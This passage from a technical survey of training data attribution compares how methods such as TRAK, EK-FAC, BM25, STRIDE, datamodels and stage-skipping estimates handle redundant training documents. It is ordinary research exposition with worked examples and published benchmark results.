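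The most important mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most unrolling formulas assume plain SGD, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. Removing one example therefore also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes this effect. The table gives the rank correlation between its predictions and the real effects for some of the models they trained with AdamW.

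| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (one billion parameters) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (one billion parameters) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every case, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) makes a similar correction to that method. Most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps left after the model used the example. Deng and colleagues also found a formula that predicts, without any retraining, which examples have the largest errors. In small image models, the rank correlation between its predictions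 and the real errors was between 0.83 and 0.89.

The estimates are therefore least reliable for examples from early in a run, which ideal TracIn often credits most. A developer could reduce the error by applying the method separately to short stretches of training, but this wouldn't reveal whether later documents would have taught the same behaviour.

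## Tests of whether attribution finds the documents that taught a fact

Retraining without a document shows whether a model needed it. Another kind of test uses an invented fact, so researchers know which documents taught it. They train a model on documents that state the fact and check whether an attribution method ranks those documents first. When many documents state the same fact, some well-known methods do badly on this test, while simple word matching does well. Much of the failure comes from poor estimates and can be fixed. But even if a method finds every document that states the fact, that doesn't show that the model needed any of them.

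### Planting a fact

Because an invented fact appears nowhere else, the researchers know which documents could have taught it. They ask the model a question about the fact and have the attribution method rank all the training documents. If N documents state the fact, recall is the share of them ranked in the top N.

Suppose any three of ten documents would have been enough to teach the fact. Removing any one of the ten would still leave enough, so their exact leave-one-out effects are all zero. Ranking documents by these effects would fail this test, because full recall requires all ten at the top. The test is closer to the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) criterion, which counts all ten as causes.

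In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to vary the number of documents per fact. Earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether influence functions beat word matching, and they differed in too many ways to tell why.

The main task uses facts about invented functions, each of which returns the same value for every input. The researchers added the function names and values as new tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The test questions use a phrasing and input numbers that these documents avoid, so Qwen3.5-4B can't answer by repeating a memorised string.

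A harder version adds one distractor for every document. If the function f7 always returns v7, a test question might be "The output of f7(67) is", and a distractor might be "The output of g7(12) is v7". The distractor shares the question's wording and answer but is about a different function, so it provides no evidence about f7.

### From one document to fifty

The table gives average recall for 50 functions. TRAK and EK-FAC are approximations to influence functions, and Grad-Dot multiplies the gradients of the question and the document. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

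| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | Grad-Dot | BM25 | EK-FAC, with distractors | BM25, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.89 |

TRAK's recall falls sharply as the number of documents grows, and EK-FAC's falls less sharply. With distractors, TRAK's recall never exceeds 0.01. In another task, the model learns invented rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as that suitcases with a red strap go to the queue called Birch. No gradient-based method scores above 0.32 on this task, while BM25 scores 1.00 throughout.

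BM25 does well on the functions because each function's name appears in every document about it and in no others. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would produce the same ranking for a model that had never trained on these documents. Its success shows that the documents are easy to find, not that they influenced the answer.

Word matching should be less useful when a document's wording is a poor guide to whether it contains the fact. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and several variants of each. The variants included paraphrases and "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised some test questions, for example as role-play. The best of eleven text-matching baselines (BM25 was not among them) placed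 a correct document in its top ten for 37.3% of responses on average. A scorer they trained on pairs of responses and sources reached 52.2%.

That is a harder test of matching, but it shows little about how a method handles redundancy. A paraphrase counts as correct, and one correct document in the top ten earns a full score, so a method can miss all the other versions without losing points.

### Confident tokens and short distractors

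To find out why the gradient methods fail, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into the contributions of its tokens. They found that the tokens stating the fact often contributed very little, partly because of the loss used to calculate the gradients.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction, but their sizes differ:

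cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

If p is 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. A model that has learned a function's value predicts it confidently wherever it appears in the training documents. The tokens that state the fact therefore contribute almost nothing, much like the ten copies in the ridge example.

The other problem is averaging over the whole document. Suppose a 240-token document has ten tokens that each score 1, and the rest score 0. Its average is about 0.04. A 12-token distractor with only one token scoring 1 has an average of about 0.08, so it ranks higher. If we average only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the document gets 1 and the distractor gets 0.1.

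Yu and colleagues call this problem "dilution". Here the other tokens in a document swamp the evidence it contains, whereas in the ten-document example, "dilution" meant that each document added a little to the behaviour.

The repair uses the log-odds gradient and averages only the top ten tokens. In one model, with 50 documents per fact and distractors present, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01 before the repair. It rose to 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds alone, and to 1.00 with both. The full repair added 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods that originally used cross-entropy and allow token-by-token scoring. These gains are averages over the function task, the version with distractors and the queue rules.

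The two changes matter in different settings. Without distractors, the log-odds alone raised Grad-Dot's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, while the top ten tokens alone raised it only to 0.12, so irrelevant tokens were not the main obstacle. With distractors, the log-odds alone gave an average recall of 0.05 when token scores were averaged over the document and 0.85 when they were summed, so much of the harm from averaging came from favoring short documents.

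The repair has limits. Standard TRAK compresses a document's whole gradient at once, so it has no token scores to select from, and switching to the log-odds left its recall at 0.07 with 50 documents. On the queue rules, the repair raised EK-FAC's average recall from 0.19 to 0.55, still far below BM25. Selecting ten tokens was not best for every task, and an auditor who doesn't already know the right documents has no obvious way to choose the number.

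### Which failures come from redundancy?

The clearest evidence of estimation error comes from the models that had one document per fact. Removing that document would have left the model with no way to learn the fact, so redundancy can't explain why Grad-Dot found the document only 1% of the time and TracIn found it 11% of the time.

Some of TRAK's decline also comes from estimation error, because the standard version loses information when it compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers and left the formula unchanged, recall with 50 documents rose from 0.07 to 0.51.

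The falling recall could partly reflect how many times each document was used in training. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at roughly 1,000, so each document was used 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50.

The five-document set for each function is its 50-document set with 45 documents removed. Models trained on the five-document sets still answered all the test questions correctly, so accuracy didn't depend on those 45 documents, even as a group. Their leave-one-out effects on accuracy should be zero, like those of documents about other functions. The repaired version of EK-FAC nevertheless ranked all 50 documents at the top.

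Ranking documents by the gradient of the log-odds is right for finding which documents stated the fact, but it doesn't better estimate what would happen if one were removed. An influence function needs the gradient of the loss that the model trained on. Switching to the log-odds removes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This factor is small because the model has already learned the token. The log-odds score roughly measures how strongly the document would teach the answer to a model that was less sure of it.

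It is unclear which explanation applies to the queue rules. Even after the repair, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.41 with 50. The estimates may still be poor. But documents about other rules may also have helped the model learn to answer this kind of question, and the benchmark counts retrieving those documents as an error.

### Removing the documents that state a fact

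Yu and colleagues also ran a removal experiment on FTRACE-TREX, an older benchmark of about 1.56 million training examples. Its annotations list the examples that state each fact. They chose 50 facts that a small language model had learned from this data, removed 11,522 examples in different ways, and retrained. Models retrained without any removal answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average.

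| How the removed examples were chosen | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated examples | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example annotated as stating the facts had less effect than removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest, most of which were not annotated. A method that scored perfectly at finding the annotated examples would therefore have been a poor guide to what to delete.

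One reason is that the high-ranking examples also taught the model how to answer a type of question. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected with both changes lowered accuracy by about 14 points on other facts of the same types. The annotations may also have missed examples that state the facts differently. The 9-point figure is uncertain because it comes from three retrained models, compared with eight for TRAK and EK-FAC.

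Using the log-odds improved the choice of which examples to remove in this experiment, even though it doesn't estimate the effect of removing one example. This is possible because the experiment removed thousands of examples together, while cross-entropy gradients reflect what each example adds when all the others are present.

### Models trained with and without a property

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) established what a group of examples had taught by removing it from the training data, then tested whether attribution could find that group. They worked mainly with grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they trained one model on a whole corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contained the pattern. Their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

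They then kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the other model got wrong. A model got a sentence right if it gave the correct version, such as "The boy hurt himself", a higher probability than an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself". For these sentences, the removed examples had made a difference as a group, although any one example might still have been redundant.

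The researchers ranked the training examples by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The last three columns give the percentage of the ten highest-scoring examples that contained the pattern. GradSim compares gradients directly, while TrackStar and K-FAC also adjust for curvature. All figures are for the largest training set.

| Pattern | Accuracy with → without the examples | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
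|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 75.0% → 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | 86.0% → 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% → 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% → 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

Apart from BM25, K-FAC did best on all four patterns, with success ranging from 30% to 86%. BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, did about as well as K-FAC on question word order, and did worse than K-FAC on the other two patterns. Its reflexive score is unsurprising because the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in the word that BM25 needs to match.

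The methods did worse on facts about the world, such as which country's capital is Warsaw. At most 35% of the top ten examples mentioned both the subject and the answer for a model trained on a general corpus, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples mentioned only one of the two, and 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These categories overlap. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on scaling every example's gradient to the same size, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Short distractors had a similar advantage in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues.

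An example can be relevant without containing the target pattern. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Many of the high-scoring examples without the full pattern had partial cues of this kind. They plausibly helped, though nobody removed them to check, so the percentages in the table are probably better read as a lower limit on the share of top examples that were relevant.

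A model can still get many facts right after the sentences that state them are removed from its training data. For each fact that the Wikipedia model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and often sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained on the full data got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the model trained without the removed sentences got 261 of those wrong. It might have got the other 400 or so right because of indirect evidence, sentences that the filter missed, or lucky guesses based on common answers.

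The researchers left these surviving facts out of their main test because they had no evidence that the removed sentences had taught those facts. The results therefore don't show how attribution performs when a whole group of examples is redundant. They also provide little evidence about exact copies, because the researchers had deleted repeated sentences from the general corpus. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

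### When methods disagree

Attribution methods that measure the same thing should rank the same documents similarly. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-similarity models, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five datasets and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents from each dataset.

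Methods from different families agreed little. The correlation between gradient-based rankings and those from text-similarity models was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word-based and text-similarity methods.

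For gradient similarity and influence functions, accuracy on pairs of documents was high, but their full rankings had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take such cases as a sign that methods can agree on which of two documents matters more even if their overall rankings differ. Reversed rankings could also explain the result, because their test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks every document in exactly the reverse order therefore counts as perfectly predictable. For a single query, agreement on 75% of pairs corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of 0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the rankings match for some queries and are reversed for others, which is a serious disagreement for an auditor.

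When the researchers read some of the top-ranked documents, they found that word matching often picked up repeated instructions and prompt templates. Other methods sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when a model's knowledge ends. The two differ in subject, but both train the model to answer in an unusual way. Which grouping is more useful depends on whether the goal is to find the source of a phrase or of a way of responding.

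Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make about the data and ignore negative results from others. Results on the function benchmark could easily be misused this way. With 50 documents per fact and distractors, standard TRAK finds none of the right documents, so a developer could cite it to deny that those documents taught the model anything. BM25 finds 89% of them, so an accuser could cite it as evidence that they did, even though BM25 would give the same result for a model that had never seen them.

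## Attributing a behaviour to groups of examples

A method can find every document that states a fact without showing how many of them the model needed to learn it. Answering that question requires studying documents in groups. Someone who wants to end a behaviour needs a group whose removal would end it, while someone who wants to explain the behaviour may look for a group that would have been enough to produce it. When data are redundant, many different groups usually qualify in either case. Most methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that the effects of examples add up, or by leaving someone else to choose the groups.

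### Two questions, many answers

For the ten harmful documents, there are 45 minimal deletion sets of eight documents each and 120 minimal sufficient sets of three.

If adding documents never switches the behaviour off, a deletion ends the behaviour exactly when it removes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. Otherwise some sufficient set would remain intact. Each additional document that can substitute for another creates new sufficient sets, and the deletion has to remove a member of each of those too. This is why a thousand harmful documents would be much harder to remove than ten, even though three would still be enough to produce the behaviour.

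An auditor who could retrain the model without limit could find a minimal sufficient set by deleting the documents one at a time, retraining after each deletion, and restoring any document whose removal made the behaviour disappear. Going through the ten documents from 1 to 10 leaves documents 8, 9 and 10, while going in reverse leaves 1, 2 and 3. Both answers are correct, but an auditor who published only one would be accusing three authors because of the order of deletion.

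The procedure also doesn't always find the smallest set. Suppose one of ten documents is enough by itself to produce the behaviour, and without it, any three of the other nine are enough but no two are. If the auditor deletes that one document first, the procedure ends with three of the others.

### What to report instead of one set

One option is to report the sizes of the smallest sufficient set and the smallest set whose deletion removes the behaviour, which are three and eight here. A behaviour that comes in degrees requires cutoffs. For example, a set could count as sufficient if it produces at least 90% of the full effect, and a deletion could count as successful if at most 10% remains. With these cutoffs, both sizes are nine if each of the ten documents adds a tenth of the behaviour. Reporting both sizes therefore distinguishes redundancy, where a few documents are enough but many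 must be deleted, from dilution, where both sizes are large.

Another option is membership frequency, the share of minimal sets that contain a given document. Each of the ten interchangeable documents belongs to 80% of the minimal deletion sets and 30% of the minimal sufficient sets. Membership frequency can differ between documents that have the same degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's definition. In the case with one strong document, all ten documents have the same responsibility, but the strong one belongs to all 36 minimal deletion sets and each of the others belongs to 28.

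The frequencies for sufficient sets are misleading in the same case. Of the 85 minimal sufficient sets, one contains only the strong document and the other 84 are groups of three ordinary documents. Each ordinary document appears in 28 sets and the strong document in only one, so the strong document looks the least important. When documents differ in strength, the deletion sets are the better guide.

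The auditor can measure a dose-response curve without finding any of these sets, by deleting a random share of a pool of suspect documents, retraining, and repeating this with larger and larger shares. The pool can contain many harmless documents, as long as it includes the harmful ones. The table shows the average strength of the behaviour when each document in the pool is deleted independently with the same probability.

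| Probability of deletion | Average strength if any three of ten suffice | Average strength if each adds a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The curve doesn't attribute the behaviour to any individual document, which seems right when the documents are interchangeable. Its main weakness is that the pool may be incomplete. If three harmful documents are outside the pool, the curve stays flat no matter how much of the pool the auditor deletes.

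### Searching one step at a time

Nobody can test every subset of a large corpus, so researchers use shortcuts to search for influential groups. The simplest is to score each example separately and take those with the highest scores. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) points out that this ignores interactions between examples and overcounts near-duplicates.

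Greedy search picks the example with the largest effect, recalculates the effects of the rest, and picks again. But deleting the first seven of the ten harmful documents has no effect, so until then the search is as likely to delete an unrelated document as a harmful one. Building up a sufficient set from nothing has the same problem, since adding the first two harmful documents also has no effect.

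Greedy search can fail even when deleting a single example changes the behaviour. Suppose either of two copies of a page is enough to produce 0.9 of a behaviour, and an unrelated page adds the other 0.1. A greedy search for the best two deletions removes the unrelated page first, because deleting either copy alone changes nothing. The second deletion can remove only one copy, so the behaviour falls by 0.1 in total, whereas deleting both copies would have lowered it by 0.9.

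A theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible result if no addition to the set does harm and each addition matters less as the set grows. These conditions often hold when choosing data to train on, because the second copy of a lesson adds less than the first. The guarantee doesn't cover deleting redundant data, where a search for a deletion set would be most useful, because removing the last copy matters more than removing the first.

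### Datamodels

A datamodel tries to predict what would happen after training on any subset of the data. Ilyas and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, describe the simplest version, which gives each example a score and predicts the model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. With a constant c, the prediction is

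v(S) ≈ c + Σ τᵢ,

where τᵢ is the score of example i and the sum runs over the examples in S. One way to obtain the scores is to train many models on random subsets and fit the formula to the results.

If each example has an even chance of inclusion, the best-fitting scores are the Banzhaf values. The ten documents get about 0.07 each and the recipe gets 0, which correctly identifies the harmful documents. But the constant is 0.59, so the formula predicts a strength of 1.30 with all ten documents and 0.59 with none, while the true values are 1 and 0. These predictions are wrong because a straight line can't fit a curve that is flat almost everywhere and then drops suddenly.

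The size of the random subsets also affects how much an auditor can learn. A random half of the data contains fewer than three of the ten documents only 5.5% of the time, and with twenty harmful documents this falls to 0.02%. An auditor could then train thousands of models and see the behaviour disappear at most once or twice. In the ten-document case, keeping a random quarter of the data would remove the behaviour in 53% of models, which would give the auditor much more information about the threshold.

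Researchers often grade attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicts and the actual outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. Georgiev and colleagues also use a removal test, in which they retrain without the images that seem most influential for a particular output. The score takes less compute because researchers can reuse the same models for every output, while the removal test needs new models for each one.

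For redundant data, the removal test is the better of the two because it can deliberately delete a whole group of examples that could substitute for one another. If deleting 200 examples ends a behaviour, the smallest set whose deletion would end it has at most 200 members. If the behaviour persists, the test shows much less, because the method may have chosen the wrong 200.

### Information lost and information gained

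Tailor and colleagues score whole subsets without assuming that effects add up. Let f be the model's output for some test input, and let H be its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the output is. They define

information loss of S = H(f | D∖S) − H(f | D),

information gain of S = H(f) − H(f | S).

Information loss is the uncertainty that returns when S is deleted from the full dataset, so it corresponds to the question about deletion. Information gain is the uncertainty that S alone would remove, so it corresponds to the question about sufficiency.

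A trained network gives one fixed output for each input, so the entropy of that output isn't informative. The researchers therefore replace the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a range of uncertainty to each prediction. This model treats two inputs as related if changes in the network's parameters affect its outputs for them similarly.

The ten identical examples from the ridge regression show how copies affect the scores. If the prior variance of f and the noise variance of each example are both 1, the variance of f after n copies is 1/(n + 1). The difference between two entropies, in nats, is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances.

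| Number of copies in S | Information loss | Sum of the copies' individual losses | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 1.20 |

The loss from removing copies grows faster as more are removed, while the gain from adding them levels off. Both reach 1.20 for the full group, so the method handles this kind of redundancy well.

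Scoring examples by how much they reduce uncertainty has two drawbacks for tracing harmful behaviour. First, uncertainty in the Gaussian process depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so two copies of a photograph get the same score even if one has the wrong label. The score shows how much an example affects an output, but not in which direction. Second, an example can reduce uncertainty without changing behaviour. A model can already be confident in a harmful answer after three documents, and further documents that make it slightly more confident will still get credit.

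Information loss takes a lot of computation, so Tailor and colleagues often use information gain instead. They justify this by proving that the two scores are equal to a first approximation when the noise is large. But the term the scores share is a sum of separate contributions from each example, so with a noise variance of 10,000, removing all ten copies has almost exactly ten times the effect of removing one. The two scores therefore agree under dilution but can differ greatly under redundancy.

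Information gain doesn't always have the diminishing returns that the 63% guarantee requires, although the paper also says that it does. Suppose one example reveals the sum of the quantity we want and an unrelated quantity, and another reveals only the unrelated quantity. The second example is useless alone but useful alongside the first, because it tells us how much to subtract.

The scores still did well in retraining tests. The researchers took test examples that a model classified correctly, removed the training examples that each method chose, retrained the model, and checked whether it now misclassified the test examples. On a clothing dataset, removing the examples chosen by their scores caused more mistakes than removing those chosen by any rival method, at every number of removals. On CIFAR-10, TRAK did nearly as well, and on a language task an influence-function method did better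 when few examples were removed.

In another test, they stamped a small pattern on 50 images from each class of CIFAR-10 and gave those images a wrong label, so that the model learned to misclassify images with the pattern. Ranking by information loss put all 50 relevant images in the top 50. The influence-function method found only 5.8% of them, plausibly because each image had many substitutes. But comparing the model's internal representations found 98.5%, so a subset score was hardly necessary for this test.

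Training on only 500 images, 1% of CIFAR-10, gave an accuracy of 35.3% when the images were selected by information gain, compared with 30.8% when they were selected at random and 23.2% when they were selected by influence functions. Information loss did much worse than information gain, so the examples whose removal harms the model most are evidently not the ones that are most useful by themselves.

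### What STRIDE assumes

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, return to individual scores but estimate them from measurements on groups. They assume that the effect of removing any set of examples is the sum of its members' individual effects, and that only a small fraction of the training data has much effect on any one output. If both assumptions hold, a few hundred measurements on overlapping groups can be enough to find the influential examples among millions, much as a laboratory can find a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

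The additive assumption fails for the ten documents, because their individual effects are all 0 while their joint effect is 1. If we allow some error for small removals, the best compromise is a score of 1/15 for each document. These scores predict a loss of 0.47 after seven removals, when the true loss is 0, and 0.53 after eight, when the true loss is 1.

The ten documents satisfy the sparsity assumption, but a thousand would strain it. By the paper's rule of thumb, finding k influential examples among n takes roughly k × log(n/k) groups. For 50 examples among 11.4 million, that is about 617 groups, and the researchers used 1,000. A thousand interchangeable documents would require about 9,300 groups.

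The researchers report very sparse scores, with only about 55 non-zero for a typical output of a pretrained model. This is weak support for the assumption, because their calculation penalises non-zero scores and would tend to produce sparse scores anyway. Their fine-tuned models fit the assumption less well. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, about a third of the examples had non-zero scores, and the top tenth held only 18% of the total influence.

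STRIDE learns small adjustments to a finished model's output, one for each group of examples, instead of retraining the model. Each adjustment makes the model better at predicting its group while leaving other predictions largely unchanged, and an extra training term pushes the effects of the adjustments to be additive. Applying an adjustment resembles giving its group more emphasis, so STRIDE also doesn't measure removal directly. A harmful document with nine substitutes could therefore still get a positive score, which would help an auditor find it but would not estimate the effect of deleting it.

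In tests against models retrained on subsets, the rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18 for language models with up to 1.38 billion parameters. This was the highest correlation among the methods compared, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. For small image classifiers, removing the highest-scoring examples usually lowered the model's confidence much more than removing random ones did.

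In a contamination test, the researchers fine-tuned models on web text with some mathematics problems inserted 100 times each. The models solved 82–90% of the inserted problems and 10–12% of others. A method succeeded on an inserted problem if the matching training text received one of its 100 highest or 100 lowest scores. STRIDE succeeded for 32.6% of problems, LoGRA for 62.1%, and the two together for 74.2%. Since STRIDE's lowest score is zero, some of its successes were cases where it gave the matching text no influence.

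Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the additive assumption may fail under extreme changes in the data or for some kinds of memorisation. It can also fail in ordinary cases where a model can learn the same thing from several pages, as with the ten documents.

### Changing the unit

Another approach is to treat a larger body of data as one source. If all ten harmful documents come from one dataset, deleting that dataset ends the behaviour, so the dataset has a but-for effect even though no single document does. But this result depends on how the data is divided into sources.

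| How the ten documents are grouped | Group that passes the but-for test |
|---|---|
| Ten groups of one | None |
| Groups of five and five | None |
| Groups of seven and three | None |
| Groups of eight and two | The group of eight |
| One group of ten | The group of ten |

A group passes the but-for test only if it holds at least eight of the ten documents. In the row with eight and two, the group of two gets an effect of zero, although its documents are just like the others. In the row with seven and three, neither group passes, although each would have been enough by itself. A company that bought all ten documents from one supplier could remove the but-for effect by recording the purchase as two datasets.

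The natural way to group examples depends on the purpose. Grouping by author or supplier makes sense for payment, and scoring suppliers instead of documents also removes the reward for submitting copies. Grouping by dataset is convenient for a developer, who can usually leave a dataset out of the next training run. Both kinds of group can still be redundant, because different authors write about the same things and different web collections contain the same pages. Grouping by topic is the best fit when many documents teach the same lesson, but someone has to sort the documents by what they teach, and documents that teach the same trait may have no subject in common.

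*From Points to Coalitions* automates the grouping by sorting the data into clusters of similar examples and repeatedly dividing those into smaller clusters. It calculates Shapley values for a few large clusters, then divides each cluster's credit among its parts in proportion to what each part could achieve alone. This is much faster because each Shapley calculation involves only a few clusters.

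The cluster boundaries also affect these scores. Suppose a cluster holds all ten documents, and its parts hold eight and two of them. Ignoring an extra term that rewards groups for separating the labels, the eight documents share all the credit and the two get none, because the two could achieve nothing alone. By default, the method also makes the clusters similar in size. A lesson that appears in many documents is therefore likely to be spread over several clusters, each of which may look dispensable.

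### Unlearning a class or a style

Even with large units, someone has to find out what the model would do without each one. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, avoid most of the retraining by making a finished image generator forget one group at a time. The group's score for a generated picture is

L(full model) − L(model after forgetting the group),

where L is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the picture. A high score means that the picture became much less likely.

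For generators that don't take text prompts, the researchers make the model forget a group of pictures by giving it noisy versions of them and training it to turn these into similar pictures from the remaining data, while keeping its predictions for the remaining data close to what they were. If the remaining data contain near-copies of the unwanted pictures, this training changes little and the score is close to zero, as it would be with real retraining.

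A test on CIFAR-10 compared the scores with models retrained from scratch, leaving out one of the ten classes each time. For 2,048 generated pictures, forgetting identified the same most influential class as retraining 72.7% of the time. Forgetting took about 2 hours, compared with 208 for retraining. Comparing the pictures by visual similarity identified the same class 66.2% of the time. DAS, which scores individual images and then averages the scores by class, did so 71.6% of the time, so speed is the main reason to score groups directly. Both methods ranked the full set of ten classes poorly, with a correlation of about 0.27.

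They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, on 60 artistic styles and tested 16 of them. Agreement was 45.6%, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity. The retrained models all started from the same Stable Diffusion model, which had already learned from a huge collection of pictures. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving a style out of fine-tuning, and a low score could mean that the model had already learned a very similar style in its earlier training.

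Murata and colleagues interpret a score near zero or below as a sign that the group had little influence. That inference is safe only if no other group can take its place. Their styles include crayon drawings and artists' sketches. If either style alone were enough for the model to generate a particular drawing, both could score close to zero. Forgetting both styles together would test this, but the paper's groups don't overlap and are removed only one at a time.

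### Skipping a training stage

Developers usually train a model in stages, such as pretraining on a large corpus and then fine-tuning on smaller datasets. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) estimate how the finished model would have behaved if one stage had been skipped. Like unrolling methods, their method estimates the effect of each step in that stage by following its change to the parameters through the rest of training. They then add up these effects. Their calculation includes momentum, which carries part of each parameter change over to later steps, and weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters.

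They checked the estimates by retraining without each stage. For three-stage runs on photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays, the correlations between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.55 to 0.98. These correlations were calculated across test examples, so they measure how well the estimates identified the examples a stage affected most, but not whether the estimates were the right size.

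The scores also helped to remove unwanted associations. In the experiment with faces, a model learning to recognise blonde hair also learned information about gender. The researchers divided its training into ten stages. Skipping the two that seemed most responsible lowered the model's average log-likelihood for the correct gender by 0.11, while skipping the stage with the most negative score raised it by 0.09.

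Adding up the effects of individual steps underestimates a stage's effect when its steps are redundant with one another. If the ten identical examples that each halve the remaining error form one stage, the sum is about 0.01 instead of 0.999, the same mistake that MAGIC makes. Each step's effect is estimated with the later steps still in place to make up for its absence, even when those steps belong to the stage being skipped.

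The paper gives an upper limit on the error, which is zero in this example. The limit doesn't apply to the sum of the steps, because the proof uses a slightly different estimate in which the skipped steps don't make up for one another. That estimate gives exactly 0.999, so it is the better choice for long stages with repetitive data.

Redundancy between stages is harder to handle because it affects the true answer as well as the estimate. If five of the ten examples are in one stage and five in the next, skipping either stage alone lowers the output by only 0.03, while skipping both lowers it by 0.999. If a model could have learned a behaviour in either pretraining or fine-tuning, skipping only one of them would have almost no effect on that behaviour.

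Zhang and colleagues found a related problem when they planted poisoned images in CIFAR-10. The scores clearly identified the poisoned batches when those contained only poisoned images and the others only normal ones, but when every batch contained a mixture, the scores no longer separated harmful batches from harmless ones. They suggest scoring individual examples instead, but when many examples are interchangeable, each would again score near zero.

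The effect of a training stage also depends on its settings, not just its data. In one experiment, reducing the size of the training steps tenfold partway through a run lowered the scores of the later steps, even though the images came from the same dataset. When a developer attributes a behaviour to a stage, the cause may therefore be the training settings as much as the documents.

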